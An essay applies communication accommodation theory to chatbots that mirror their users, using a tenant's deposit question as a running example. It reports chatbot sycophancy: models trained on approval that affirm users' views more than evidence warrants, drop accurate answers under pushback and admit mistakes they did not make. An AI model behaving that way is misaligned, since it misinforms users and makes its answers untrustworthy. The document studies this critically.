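# Communication accommodation theory and chatbots that mirror their users

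## What the theory says and why it is applied to chatbots

In social psychology, communication accommodation theory describes how people adjust their communication to one another and how listeners judge them for it. Howard Giles began it in 1973 with work on accents. Researchers have since extended it to gesture, writing and, more recently, conversation with machines. Chatbots are an interesting case because they answer people who write in very different ways, and because their developers train them partly on what people approve of.

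A tenant might ask a chatbot, "ngl my landlord is being ridiculous, he cant keep my deposit just cuz i painted one wall right??" If the landlord may deduct the cost of repainting but must return the rest, the chatbot could give that same answer in three styles. It could move toward the tenant's way of writing, which accommodation theorists call convergence, and reply, "ugh, annoying. he can prob take off what it costs to repaint but not keep the whole thing". It could write the kind of tidy paragraph it gives everybody, which they call maintenance. Or it could become stiffer than usual, which they call divergence, and explain that "a landlord is generally entitled to the reasonable cost of reinstatement, and to no more".

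### The basic terms

Convergence means changing how one communicates to be more like the other person, divergence means changing it to be less like them, and maintenance means keeping one's own way of communicating whatever the other person does. *Communication Accommodation Theory* (Gallois, Ogay and Giles, 2005), a history of the field by three of its contributors, defines the terms in much the same way. Because convergence requires a change, a chatbot that writes "ugh, annoying" to everybody has not converged on this tenant, even if the two sound alike.

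People converge often and mostly without planning to. Dragojevic, Gasiorek and Giles (2016), in *Accommodative Strategies as Core of the Theory*, describe someone who temporarily could only whisper and was surprised when other people whispered back. Giles, Coupland and Coupland (1991), in *Communication, context, and consequence*, list studies of convergence in features such as utterance length, speech rate, pauses, response time, gesture and posture. They also cite an analysis of John Dean's Watergate testimony, which found that the formality of his vocabulary shifted toward that of the senator questioning him.

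Convergence can be full or partial. In an example from Giles and colleagues, a person who speaks 50 words a minute meets one who speaks 100. Speeding up to 100 is full convergence, and speeding up to 75 is partial. Convergence can also be upward, toward a variety of the language that people generally regard as prestigious, or downward, toward a less prestigious one. Chatbots mostly write edited standard prose by default, so a chatbot that converges on a casual writer usually converges downward.

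Speakers may also converge on one feature or several, and may converge on some while diverging on others. Giles and colleagues report a 1988 study by Bilous and Krauss, which found that women talking with men converged on the men's total number of words and on interruptions, but diverged in laughter. A chatbot might similarly match a user's message length closely but not match the user's slang at all, so a question about whether it converges needs to specify which feature.

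Adjustment is called over-accommodation when the listener judges that it goes further than they need or want, and under-accommodation when they judge that it falls short. Because both depend on the listener's judgement, counting words cannot show whether they have occurred. Gallois and colleagues give the example of "foreigner talk", in which a speaker tries to help a foreigner by using a simplified, loud and exaggerated version of the language that may be harder to follow than the ordinary one. They write that over-accommodation often takes the form of "patronizing or ingratiating moves".

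Over-convergence is measured convergence above the level that people show in comparable conversations. It is easy to confuse with talking down to a user, but a chatbot could talk down to a user while matching hardly anything in the user's writing, and it could over-converge without any user minding.

### Why speakers adjust

Accommodation theorists think speakers have three main motives for accommodating: winning approval, being understood and marking identity. The theory started with approval. In the propositions that Giles and his collaborators published in 1982, people are more likely to converge when they want the listener's approval and when the drawbacks of converging are small relative to the expected reward. Power also affects who converges more. Van den Berg's study of shops and other commercial settings in Taiwan, which Giles and colleagues cite, found that salespeople converged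 more to customers than customers did to salespeople, as one would expect, since the customers had the economic power.

Speakers may also converge or diverge because they want to be understood. Converging helps because familiar vocabulary and pace are easier for the listener to follow. As examples of divergence, Gallois and colleagues mention bilingual speakers who exaggerate their foreign accent so that listeners will attribute any breach of manners to their being foreign, and therapists who don't match how much their patients talk, to get them to talk more.

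Identity mostly explains divergence and maintenance. People in a Welsh class broadened their Welsh accents when an English-sounding interviewer asked why they were learning a "dying language". Someone who wanted only to be liked or understood would have had little reason to do that.

The desire for approval may explain less than the early theory supposed. Giles and colleagues point to Thailand, where local people in the service industries often become proficient in tourists' languages while many tourists learn little or no Thai. The locals' livelihood depends on it, and whether the tourists like them may hardly matter. The example is a useful caution when applying the theory to chatbots, because it shows that convergence can serve a practical end without affection. None of the three motives can be assumed to apply to a language model. Training can take the place of at least the approval motive,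 because it favours replies that people like, whether or not the model wants anything.

### How listeners judge the adjustment

The motives belong to the half of the theory that covers production, or why speakers adjust. The other half covers reception, or how listeners judge the adjustment. According to the 1982 propositions, listeners judge convergence favourably when it leaves what seems to them the right distance between the two styles and when they think the speaker means well. The reason a listener assigns to the speaker is called the attributed motive. It can change the judgement, as Gallois and colleagues illustrate: a listener will be pleased if they think someone has picked up their accent out of friendliness, but not if they think the person is making fun of it.

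The half of the theory about reception applies more easily to chatbots, because the listener is still a person. But a user who wonders why a chatbot is being so friendly might attribute a motive to the program, to the company that sells it, or to neither, and the older research on human speakers offers little guidance about which.

Listeners can also be wrong about whether a speaker has adjusted, so the theory separates objective accommodation, the change in speech or text that an outside observer can measure, from subjective accommodation. For instance, Giles and Bourhis (1976) found that black West Indian immigrants in a British city had converged so far on local working-class speech that they sounded indistinguishable from local whites.

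Subjective accommodation is the change that a speaker or listener believes has taken place. The immigrants in that study thought they were converging on white speech. The white residents instead heard a move toward a nonstandard urban dialect that the residents themselves were trying to lose.

Speakers can also be wrong about whether they are converging. Thakerar, Giles and Cheshire (1982) recorded pairs of people of unequal status. The lower-status speakers talked faster and in a more standard accent, and the higher-status speakers did the opposite. Each was aiming at a stereotype of the other's speech, so both believed they were converging while the measurements showed them moving apart. A high similarity score between a chatbot's text and a user's therefore does not establish that the user noticed the similarity or liked it.

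### Style and opinion

Style convergence is matching how the user writes in length, vocabulary, register, dialect, and the small grammatical words (pronouns, articles, prepositions) that people use largely without thought. Opinion convergence is matching what the user believes or wants to be true. All of the replies to the tenant so far contained the same facts. A reply in formal English such as "You are correct. Your landlord may not retain any part of the deposit" would match the tenant's false belief but not the tenant's style.

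In human conversation, too, speakers can converge in language while rejecting the listener in what they say. Giles and colleagues recall French Canadian shoppers in Montreal in the 1970s who used fluent English to ask English-speaking shop assistants for a French-speaking assistant instead.

According to *Accommodating New Vistas* (Gasiorek, Giles and Soliz, 2015), Giles first developed communication accommodation theory to explain how people manage their choice of languages, accents and dialects. Because the theory was developed mainly to explain style, applying it to a chatbot that agrees with its users extends it to the content of what is said, and that extension needs to be justified.

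There is a reasonable case for applying the theory to opinions. Giles based the approval motive on the psychologist Donn Byrne's idea that people like those they perceive as similar to themselves. A shared opinion is a similarity, just as a shared accent is. Gasiorek and colleagues write that people affiliate with others "not only through what we say, but also how we say it". The table of converged features in Giles and colleagues also has an entry that includes opinions, though this is weak evidence because its source is a 1950 study that predates the theory by more than two decades.

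Accommodation theorists judge adjustment by the listener's reaction, and consider it excessive when the listener does. This standard doesn't show whether a chatbot is right to agree with a user's opinion, because opinions, unlike accents, can be false. If a chatbot agrees with a tenant who wrongly believes that the landlord must return the whole deposit, the tenant may be glad to hear it and not find the agreement excessive, but will still be misinformed. The theory may well help explain why agreement pleases people, but judging whether the agreement was warranted requires outside evidence, in this case about deposits.

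### From accents to machines

People talk differently to different listeners. In the early 1970s, the leading approaches in sociolinguistics and psychology treated this variation as "noise", an error in the data to be ignored, according to a chapter in *Language, Communication, and Intergroup Relations*, a volume in Giles's honour. Giles and his colleagues wanted to explain it. They called their account speech accommodation theory and tested it on accents and languages, including in an early experiment with French and English speakers in Canada.

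By 1982 the theory had six propositions. In 1987 Giles, Mulac, Bradac and Johnson renamed it communication accommodation theory, by which time it also covered nonverbal behaviour and how people manage the impressions they make. By 1995 it had seventeen propositions. Gallois and colleagues cut the number to eleven in 2005, partly because researchers had found it hard to derive hypotheses that tested the longer list. Gallois and Giles had already conceded in 1998 that the whole theory could probably not be tested at once. A chatbot experiment can therefore support or undermine one of the propositions, but it is unlikely to confirm or refute the entire theory.

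Giles and Gardikiotis (2025) present the theory's recent form in *Communication Accommodation Theory*. The principles they select include the ideas that people have expectations about how much adjustment is appropriate, and that well-calibrated accommodation improves rapport and understanding while badly calibrated accommodation worsens both. They divide the field's development into seven overlapping stages, the latest focused on digital communication. Studies of communication through computers made up 4 percent of the research before 2000 and 25 percent by 2015.

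Giles and Gardikiotis are fairly optimistic about machines as conversation partners. They regard a machine's adaptation to its user as an accommodative process "with often positive results", and cite work in which people preferred voice assistants that adapted to their speed and habits of use. They also draw a distinction relevant to trust between customization, where users choose the settings themselves, and personalization, where the system adapts without users knowing. Users with more digital experience tend to prefer customization.

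Between people, over-accommodation typically draws harsher judgements than under-accommodation, according to Gasiorek and colleagues. Edwards, Edwards and Rijhwani (2023) found the reverse for social robots, which people rated more favourably when they over-accommodated than when they under-accommodated. Giles and Gardikiotis suggest that too much adjustment at least implies some effort to suit the person. That may be right, but it is an interpretation of a single study, which used robots rather than the text chatbots that most people now talk to. Still, the study shows that findings about human speakers cannot be assumed to apply to machines. As for why people accommodate to machines at all, Giles and Gardikiotis answer that "it depends" on the context, what people already believe about machines, how each side adjusts and which identities are relevant.

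Researchers who study language models have also taken up the theory. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth, in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, compared sixteen models with human speakers and found that the models converged strongly on the style of the conversation. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) examines whether users also converge on the model. They may do so only a little, at least in short exchanges. *Mind the Style* (2026), an experiment with brief, goal-oriented chats, found only limited signs, confined to particular features, that users adopted the chatbot's style.

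### Approval training and sycophancy

A chatbot begins as a base model, a language model trained only to predict text. Given the tenant's message, a base model might answer it or might just as easily continue it with more complaints about the landlord. Further training turns the base model into an instruction-tuned model, which answers as an assistant.

Part of that further training is usually approval training, in which people choose which of two replies to the same message they prefer, or rate replies one at a time. Developers collect many of these judgments and commonly train a second model to predict them. They then adjust the chatbot so that replies with high predicted approval become more likely.

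A weakness of the procedure is that it records which reply a rater chose but not why. The rater may have chosen it because it was correct, because it was clear, or because it agreed with what the rater already thought. If raters choose agreeable replies somewhat more often than their accuracy justifies, the training will push the model toward agreement, even if no rater asks for flattery and no developer intends it.

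The result is usually called sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user more than the evidence warrants. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) define it similarly in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They found that chatbots asked for advice were on average 49 percent more likely than humans to affirm the user's existing point of view, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025), which approaches sycophancy from communication theory, distinguishes informational, cognitive and affective kinds.

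Sycophancy also appears when a user merely pushes back. Axios' *AI sycophancy* (2025) describes a study by researchers at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, on how human feedback can encourage the behaviour. In the study, assistants sometimes abandoned accurate answers when the user questioned them, and tended to admit to mistakes they had not made. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew updates that it blamed for making ChatGPT excessively flattering.

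Training may not be the only reason chatbots mirror their users. Many chatbots now store details about the people who use them. Researchers at MIT and Penn State found that over long conversations such features often made a model more likely to become overly agreeable or to mirror the user's point of view, according to MIT News' *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*. The study's strength is that it observed real use, but it was small, covering 38 participants and five models over two weeks, according to Penn State.

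The main reason to apply accommodation theory to chatbots is that people who want approval converge more, and developers train chatbots to win approval. This analogy could fail. A model might match a user's style simply because predicting text well means continuing in the style of the preceding text. In that case, a base model would match the user's style too, and approval training would not be the cause.

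### Four views within the theory

Accommodation theorists disagree about how convergence affects a listener. The oldest view is that it makes the listener like and trust the speaker more, because people are drawn to those who resemble them. On this view, the chatbot that writes "ugh, annoying" should please the tenant more than the one that sends its standard paragraph, and more matching should generally please users more.

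Others think the tenant's reaction depends less on how much the chatbot matches their style than on the motive they attribute to it. The tenant will like the casual reply if it seems friendly, and dislike it if it seems like a company's way to keep customers. Ingratiation (agreeing, flattering or conforming to win someone's favour) is the perceived motive most likely to spoil the effect.

Another answer is that convergence works best when it is partial. The tenant might like a slightly relaxed reply but be irritated by one that copied the missing apostrophes, even if the tenant never wondered why the chatbot wrote that way.

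Finally, keeping one's own style can be appropriate. Gallois and colleagues note that in some relationships, such as doctor and patient or professor and student, social norms call for speech that complements the other person's rather than copying it. Similarly, a tenant who wants legal information may prefer a source that keeps a professional style over one that copies the tenant's.

These views are partly compatible. The 1982 proposition about reception already combined good intent with the right distance between speakers. But the views lead to different advice for chatbot designers, and they differ on points that evidence can address. One is how much chatbots converge, since a best amount means little until someone has measured the actual amount. Another is why they converge, because a user who suspects self-interest may be right if the cause is approval training and wrong if it is ordinary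 text prediction. The views also differ on whether users who notice the mirroring trust the chatbot less, and on where helpful adjustment becomes the kind that listeners resent, in which a chatbot imitates their dialect or talks down to them.

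## The view that converging on a listener earns liking and trust

The oldest of the four views rests on Byrne's idea of similarity-attraction, which holds that people like those who resemble them. Convergence is one of the few quick ways to become more like a listener. A speaker can't change their age or home town to match the listener's, but they can slow down, drop a technical term or switch languages.

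On this view, convergence should also please listeners because it shows respect and makes speech easier to follow. Giles and Ogay (2007), in their chapter *Communication Accommodation Theory*, argue that convergence validates the listener's own way of speaking, while a speaker who doesn't adjust seems not to value the listener's approval. They add that a common style makes the other person more predictable, which reduces uncertainty and anxiety.

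In conversations between people, these reasons usually lead to the same prediction, but they require different things of the speaker. Similarity can earn liking without any adjustment, since someone who has always had the listener's accent should be as likeable as someone who has just adopted it. To show respect, the speaker has to adjust and the listener has to notice. To be easy to understand, the speaker only has to use words and a pace that the listener finds familiar.

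Experiments on speech rate support the view fairly well. In a 1988 study by Buller and Aune, which Giles and colleagues describe, a man spoke to slow and fast talkers. Those he addressed at their own rate found him warmer and more intimate, and they were more likely to agree when he asked for volunteer help. Their agreement is stronger evidence than ratings alone, because agreeing to help a stranger is a bigger commitment than rating him favorably.

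Giles and colleagues also report that interviewers found interviewees more socially attractive when they converged on the interviewers' speech rate and response speed. Professional interviewers rated students who converged in these ways as more competent. The second result is a correlation, and more competent students may be better at adjusting.

For chatbots that answer casual writers, it matters whether people also like downward convergence. Bradac, Mulac and House found in 1988 that people judged speakers very favourably when they converged downward in lexical diversity, the range of different words a speaker uses, but Giles and colleagues cite an earlier study by Bradac and Mulac as a reason for caution.

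### The Canadian experiment

The best-known early test used a much more visible adjustment than speech rate. In *Towards a theory of interpersonal accommodation through language*, Giles, Taylor and Bourhis (1973) studied bilingual people from Canada's two main language groups. They hypothesised that the more effort a speaker from one group seemed to put into accommodating listeners from the other, the more favourably the listeners would judge him and the more effort they would put into accommodating him in return.

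The researchers divided 80 bilingual English-Canadians into four groups and tested them one at a time. Each listener sketched a picture while listening to a tape of a French-Canadian man describing it. The researchers made sure every listener knew the man could choose which language to use. The same man spoke to all four groups, using French for the first, a mixture of languages for the second, fluent English for the third and nonfluent English for the fourth. The listeners then rated the man and his performance. Finally, each recorded a description of another picture, which the same man would supposedly have to draw later.

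The ratings and recordings confirmed both hypotheses. The speaker was the same throughout, so differences between people's voices could not explain the result. The recordings were useful because they showed what listeners did for the speaker as well as what they thought of him.

The hypotheses were about effort, though, and a speaker can show more effort while sounding less like the listener. Fluent English was closest to the listeners' own speech and presumably the easiest to sketch from. Nonfluent English was less like their speech and probably harder to follow, but it let them hear that the man was struggling on their behalf. Listeners who respond only to similarity should prefer the fluent version, while those who respond to effort might like the nonfluent version as much or more. The experiment is therefore better evidence that listeners reward a speaker for trying than that they reward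 him for sounding like them.

Another reading of the recordings is that listeners who had heard the man struggle in English answered in French to make it easier for him to draw the picture. That would still be accommodation, but its purpose would be to be understood, not necessarily to return goodwill.

The finding also had to be qualified fairly soon. In *Attribution Processes and Interpersonal Accommodation in a Bilingual Setting*, Simard, Taylor and Giles (1976) concluded that the original model could not explain every choice of language without including listeners' beliefs about why speakers make those choices.

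### What the pooled research covers

By 2010 researchers had studied accommodation in many other settings. Soliz and Giles (2014), in *Relational and Identity Processes in Communication*, reviewed 149 articles published from 1973 to 2010. They then carried out a meta-analysis on a subset with 76 entries and 18,382 participants, combining the results of separate studies into overall effect sizes.

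The effect sizes in the analysis cover not only convergence but also nonaccommodation and reluctant accommodation, in which people adjust because they feel they must. The outcomes include quality of contact and relational solidarity, or how close people feel to each other. An effect size for nonaccommodation gives some evidence of what happens when a speaker fails to adjust, but it doesn't measure how much a listener's liking rises with each additional step of convergence.

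Correlations of this kind also don't show whether closeness or convergence came first. People converge more toward someone they already like. Giles and colleagues cite two studies by Welkowitz and Feldstein in which pairs who thought they had similar attitudes and personalities matched each other's pauses more closely than pairs who thought they differed. They also cite a study of Hawaiian children whose convergence depended on how likeable the other children in the group were. Closeness may therefore produce part of the convergence that accompanies it in surveys. Buller and Aune's experiment is more informative because the speaker's rate varied and the listeners' reactions followed.

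### The prediction for chatbots

The view predicts that chatbots trained to win approval will converge on their users. According to Giles and colleagues, Natale found in 1975 that people who scored higher on a measure of the need for approval converged more on their partner's loudness and pause length. They add that this need grows when the speaker expects to meet the listener again or when the listener has high status. A chatbot may have no needs, but this training still rewards it for winning approval.

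Suppose raters compare pairs of replies containing the same facts, and 55 times out of 100 they choose the one that matches the style of the user's message. Training a chatbot on these choices will then make it match its users' style more often, even if the raters never notice the matching.

The prediction is that chatbots will converge on their users and that users will like them for it. The first part depends on the second, because if people were indifferent to matching, approval training would not lead a chatbot to match them, at least in style. The argument is weaker when raters judge replies to messages that someone else wrote, because a reply full of that person's slang may not resemble the way the rater writes at all.

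There is some evidence for the first part. In *Communication Accommodation Between Large Language Models and Users Across Cultures*, Chang and Wang (2025) analysed 8,011 conversations between 1,500 people from 75 countries and various models, including GPT-4 and Claude-2. They tested whether one side's earlier style predicted the other's later style, and found that chatbots adapted to users more often than users adapted to chatbots. This result resembles the one for salespeople and customers in Taiwan, where the side that wanted something converged more. But ordinary text prediction could produce the same pattern, so the study doesn't show that a reward for approval caused it.

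### Whether people like machines that do this

The idea that people can warm to a machine that tries to please them long predates today's chatbots. In *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) had 41 people work with a computer on a cooperative task. The computer gave one group sincere praise, another generic feedback, and a third flattery, meaning praise unrelated to how well they had done.

People who got flattery felt better, thought they had performed better, and had a higher opinion of both the interaction and the computer than people who got generic feedback, even though the flattered group knew the praise did not depend on their work. Their responses were similar to those of people who got sincere praise, but the study, with about 14 people per group on average, was too small to establish that flattery and sincere praise work equally well.

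The study supports the broader claim that people can respond socially to how a computer treats them, but it tested flattery rather than convergence. It leaves open whether matching a user's style is enough to produce the same response, since matching at most implies the compliment that flattery makes explicit.

Van Pinxteren, Pluymaekers and colleagues (2023) tested matching more directly in *Effects of communication style on relational outcomes*. They ran two experiments with a virtual agent, one in a hedonic service (used for enjoyment) and one in a utilitarian service (used for a practical purpose). The agent kept to a task-oriented style, kept to a social style, or mimicked whichever style the customer had used in the previous turn. The researchers measured rapport and engagement.

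In the hedonic service, mimicry raised engagement. Rapport depended on whether the agent used social cues, and it made no difference whether the agent always used them or only imitated the customer's. In the utilitarian service, social cues again affected rapport, but mimicry had no significant effect on engagement or rapport.

An agent that stays sociable whatever the customer does is practising maintenance, so much of the benefit here came from friendliness, not convergence. The tenant's case is also ambiguous, because the reply that begins "ugh, annoying" both matches the tenant's style and expresses sympathy. If the tenant prefers it to the standard paragraph, either could be the reason. A fair comparison would include a reply that is sympathetic without copying the tenant, such as "That sounds frustrating. Your landlord may deduct the cost of repainting but must return the rest". The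 second experiment also gives little reason to expect that copying would help, since a question about a deposit is practical.

Later researchers have sometimes overstated what these experiments found. Chang and Wang cite them as evidence that style matching "significantly boosts satisfaction", but the experiments measured engagement and rapport rather than satisfaction, and a customer can be engaged by a conversation yet dissatisfied with the answer. Matching itself raised only engagement, and only in one of the two services.

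Friendliness doesn't always work either. In *How AI Chat Agents' Conversational Style Influence Customers*, Karabulut, Moore and Messinger (2025) ran online and laboratory studies of informational, normative and relational content from AI agents. MSI's *Can Consumers Relate to AI Chat Agents?*, a summary of research on the same kinds of content, reports that customers may accept information and ordinary politeness but resent relational remarks such as "how are you?" when these seem inauthentic. This is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that more social cues produce more rapport. The type of service may explain part of the difference, as may the agent's visible body in the 2023 experiments.

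### Convergence that costs nothing

The case for applying the view to chatbots is weakest where convergence earns liking because it takes effort. The French-Canadian speaker in the 1973 experiment had to work to speak English, and speakers can also give something up by converging. After Japan's defeat in the Pacific War, Emperor Hirohito travelled the country speaking in a gentle, informal style instead of the formal one expected of an emperor. Giles and Ogay write that the public approved overwhelmingly and took his manner as a sign of comradeship and shared hardship. He gave up a good deal of distance and dignity by speaking that way, which was presumably part of why people found it moving.

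A chatbot gives up nothing comparable. It can produce "he can prob take off what it costs to repaint" about as easily as the formal version, and it would do the same for anyone who wrote like the tenant, so the adjustment is poor evidence of any regard for this tenant in particular. If listeners like convergence because they see effort in it, a user who understands how easily a chatbot converges should be less impressed by it than by a person who wrote the same words.

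One answer to this objection is that the 1973 hypothesis was about the effort that listeners perceived, and people may perceive effort where there is none. Giles and Gardikiotis explain people's preference for over-accommodating robots in a similar way. The flattery experiment is a stronger answer, because participants thought better of the computer even though they knew its praise was not a response to their work.

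Effort also seems unlikely to explain why people like every kind of human convergence. A listener who hardly notices that a speaker has matched their pace and pauses can't be crediting the speaker's effort. The objection is therefore more serious for adjustments that look like choices, such as switching languages or taking up someone's slang, than for matching the length of a message or its mix of pronouns and prepositions.

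Of the three reasons for liking a speaker who converges, ease of understanding applies best to chatbots. A tenant will understand "the cost of repainting" more easily than "the reasonable cost of reinstatement", whether or not the chatbot made any effort. Giles and Gardikiotis cite a study in which older people wanted voice interfaces to match their speech rate, a similarly practical preference. But this reason only justifies matching that makes the answer clearer, such as using the tenant's vocabulary, and not leaving out apostrophes because the tenant did.

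The similarity explanation still partly applies to chatbots. The chatbot's text is more like the tenant's own, and the engagement result in the hedonic service suggests that this can have some effect. Between people, however, similar speech is often a sign of other similarities, such as a shared background or shared attitudes. A chatbot's slang is not a sign of these, and a user who remembers this may find the similarity less attractive. Users may not always keep this in mind, so the effect may well persist in casual use.

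There is less evidence that convergence earns trust than that it earns liking. Most of the human studies measured attractiveness, warmth or cooperation, and the volunteers in Buller and Aune's experiment are about the closest example of people relying on a speaker who matched them. The clearest evidence about trust in chatbots comes from Cheng and colleagues, who found that people trusted sycophantic models more. That finding is about matching opinions and may not hold for matching style, because a chatbot that agrees with users also tells them they were right.

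Respect is the reason that depends most on the speaker making an effort, or at least having a choice. A user who suspects ingratiation may discount the chatbot's matching style entirely. Another might see it as a courtesy from the people who built the chatbot, who did work to make it adaptable. Whether the tenant takes the casual reply as a sign of respect therefore depends on whom, if anyone, the tenant thinks it came from.

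## The view that listeners judge the motive behind the convergence

On the second view, whether the tenant welcomes the casual reply depends on the motive the tenant sees behind it. Accommodation theorists took this idea from attribution theory, which the psychologists Fritz Heider and Harold Kelley developed to explain how people work out the causes of one another's behaviour.

Gallois and colleagues explain that people give more credit for a welcome act when they think the person meant to do it than when the situation seems to have forced it. They also blame someone less for an unwelcome act when they think the situation forced it than when they think the person meant harm. In a bilingual city, a speaker who freely switches to the listener's language should earn more goodwill than one whose employer requires it. A speaker who doesn't switch should cause less resentment if the listener thinks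 the speaker can't.

This rule would give full credit to a salesperson who picks up a customer's accent to close a sale, because the salesperson is acting on their own intention. The 1982 proposition about reception would not, because it also requires the intention to be good. Self-interest should therefore affect listeners somewhat differently from pressure. Convergence under pressure reveals little about the speaker, so the listener has no reason to think better or worse of them. If the motive is self-interest, the listener does learn something about the speaker, and may think less of them than if they hadn't converged.

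### Choice, pressure and repeated failure

In the 1973 Canadian experiment, every listener knew the speaker could choose his language, which is the most favourable case for convergence. Simard and colleagues varied what listeners knew. Their participants were French Canadians who listened to English Canadians speaking either French or English. In one condition, the participants had no information about whether the speaker knew French. In another, the speaker was under outside pressure to use one language or the other. In the third, the participants knew the speaker could speak French.

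These conditions changed how listeners could interpret the same choice of language. A listener who doesn't know whether an English speaker can also speak French can suppose that they can't. If the listener knows that they can, speaking English looks like a refusal to use French. When the speaker is under pressure to use either language, the listener can no longer infer goodwill or a lack of it from the choice.

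Simard and colleagues wanted to show that listeners may not think well of a speaker who uses their language, or accommodate in return. Their results led them to suggest adding attributions to the original model. The results are fairly good evidence that listeners use information about motive when an experimenter supplies it. Outside experiments, listeners usually have to guess the speaker's motive, and they may not try.

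Gasiorek and Giles applied the same idea in 2012 to speech that is poorly adjusted to the listener. Gasiorek and colleagues cite that work for the claim that the benefits of accommodation depend on the motive the listener infers, and they add that the harm from poor adjustment does too. An overly technical explanation will presumably annoy people less if they think the speaker is trying to be precise than if they think the speaker is showing off.

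Listeners can also infer a motive from the speech itself. In *The Effects of Accumulated Underaccommodation on Perceptions of Underaccommodative Communication and Speakers*, 179 people did three map tasks using directions that left out information they needed. As the inadequate directions accumulated, the participants inferred less positive motives, which contributed to their overall judgements. A repeated omission looks more like indifference than oversight. A user might similarly take a chatbot's first "ugh, annoying" as sympathy but start to question the motive by the tenth, although the experiment tested too little adjustment, not too much.

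### Ingratiation and dependence

The most suspect motive is ingratiation, the subject of the psychologist Edward E. Jones's 1964 book *Ingratiation*. Jones counted agreeing with the other person's opinions among the tactics, along with compliments and favours. These acts are ingratiating because of their purpose. *Too Naïve to Lead* (Rogers, Sezer and Klein, 2023) defines flattery as praise, "whether accurate or not", that someone uses to win liking for personal gain, so even a true compliment can be flattery.

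Jones saw that ingratiators face a dilemma. People have the most reason to please someone they depend on, but that person can often see the dependence and so has the most reason to doubt what they say. An employee who praises the manager's plan just before pay reviews may well mean it, but the manager can't easily tell.

Listeners can learn much less from praise when the speaker depends on them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of a manager's plans are good. A colleague with nothing to gain praises 80 percent of the good plans and 20 percent of the bad ones, so a plan they praise has an 80 percent chance of being good. An employee who wants a raise praises 95 percent of the good plans and 85 percent of the bad ones. The manager may enjoy the employee's praise, but it raises the chance that a plan is good from 50 percent to only about 53 percent.

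People converge more toward those they depend on, so listeners have some reason to be suspicious. Giles and colleagues report Josiane Hamers's work in a bilingual industrial setting in Quebec, where foremen converged more toward managers than toward workers, and managers converged more toward higher managers than toward foremen. They also cite Genesee and Bourhis's comparison of Montreal and Quebec City, which found that people who converge toward a less prestigious minority can sometimes win considerable approval. This fits Jones's reasoning, since such speakers usually have less to gain.

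It is less clear that powerful people discount praise from those below them. *Negative Effects of Positive Feedback* describes competing predictions from existing research. Power tends to make people more optimistic and inclined to think well of themselves, so they may embrace a subordinate's praise despite having good reason to question it.

### Flattering superiors and mistreating subordinates

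Onlookers are particularly harsh when they can compare how someone treats different people. *The slime effect* (Vonk, 1998) reports five experiments on people who are pleasant to superiors and unpleasant to subordinates. In the first two, participants judged such a person extremely dislikeable and slimy. The third helped to explain why, finding that pleasant behaviour toward superiors made participants suspect an ulterior motive, which unpleasant behaviour toward subordinates then confirmed.

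The last two experiments suggest that people are quick to see this pattern, which Vonk calls "licking upward-kicking downward", and sometimes see it where it doesn't exist. In the fourth, participants wrongly saw the person as more likeable toward superiors. In the fifth, they noticed the pattern without prompting, regardless of how much time they had to think.

People also judge pleasant behaviour less favourably when it is directed at a superior, even when they have no bad behaviour to compare it with. In *Differential evaluations of likeable and dislikeable behaviours enacted towards superiors and subordinates*, Vonk (1999) had 129 people judge 20 behaviours aimed at either superiors or subordinates. They rated likeable behaviours more moderately when they were aimed at superiors. This is a much milder judgement than "extremely dislikeable and slimy", which suggests that a possible selfish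 motive only somewhat lowers people's opinion of a speaker until further evidence makes that motive seem likely.

Users can compare how a chatbot treats different people, even though it has no subordinates to mistreat. If the landlord asked the same chatbot about the deposit and it agreed with the landlord just as warmly, the tenant would have good reason to think its agreement depended on who was asking. Most users never see anyone else's conversation, so they rarely get the kind of evidence that led Vonk's participants to judge so harshly.

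### How well ingratiation works

Despite these suspicions, ingratiation usually works to some extent. Gordon (1996), in *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations*, combined earlier studies and found a small positive effect on evaluations of performance and a significantly stronger one on liking. An employee who flatters the boss may become better liked without getting a much better appraisal. This is a reason not to assume that users who like a chatbot more also trust it more.

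*Political Skills which Increase Income*, an online article that summarises Gordon's results, gives the number of studies as 69 and reports an effect size for each tactic as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages in units of standard deviation. The effect sizes were 0.31 for flattery, 0.23 for agreeing with the other person's opinions and 0.05 for doing favours. If the judgements follow a normal distribution, 0.31 means that a randomly chosen person who has been flattered will give a more favourable judgement than a randomly chosen person who has not about 59 times out of 100. That advantage is modest, but a training process that compares many replies could still pick it up.

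Both Gordon and the summary treat transparency, meaning how obvious the ingratiation is, as an important influence on these effects. According to the summary, ingratiation works less well when the target recognises it, but people generally still appreciate it somewhat.

Laboratory studies also found much larger effects than studies in real settings, where the average effect was negative. A comment under the article points out that the setting no longer predicted the effect once Gordon controlled for transparency. A plausible explanation is that colleagues know how a person usually behaves and can tell when they are putting on an act. Brief experiments with an unfamiliar chatbot may therefore overstate how well mirroring works on people who use a chatbot every day.

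### The target and the onlooker

Gordon found that the effect also depended on whether the person judging was the target of the ingratiation or an onlooker. Rogers and colleagues explain why targets tend to be more generous. People enjoy praise and find it hard to dislike someone who thinks highly of them. Most people also have a fairly good opinion of themselves, so praise tends to seem correct, and they often don't examine the motive behind it. Onlookers don't get this pleasure, so they notice the flatterer's likely motive more.

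The same act can therefore improve one relationship and damage another. *Sucking-up in Context* (Kim, 2019) cites research in which ingratiation improved employees' relationships with their supervisors, and other research in which employees who saw their supervisor try to win favor with superiors had worse relationships with that supervisor. Kim also argues that the reaction depends on how common ingratiation is in the team. Flattery stands out when nobody else flatters the boss, but when everyone does, anyone who abstains may look bad. If this is right, mirroring might attract less suspicion as more chatbots do it, because users come to regard it as normal.

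Onlookers may also think less of the person who accepts the flattery. Across thirteen studies with 4,612 participants, Rogers and colleagues found that people who saw a leader grant favours to flatterers often concluded that the leader had naively fallen for the flattery. They rated the leader as less competent and came to doubt the fairness of the whole organisation. If a tenant shows friends a chatbot's glowing endorsement of the tenant's case, they might think the tenant naive for similar reasons.

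Onlookers can react badly to a compliment even when it seems sincere. In *Observing flattery*, Chan and Sengupta studied such compliments and argue that onlookers may approve of them on reflection, but react less favourably at first because they compare themselves with the person who received the compliment. This matters less for chatbots, since an onlooker who envies the tenant's compliments can get some from the same program.

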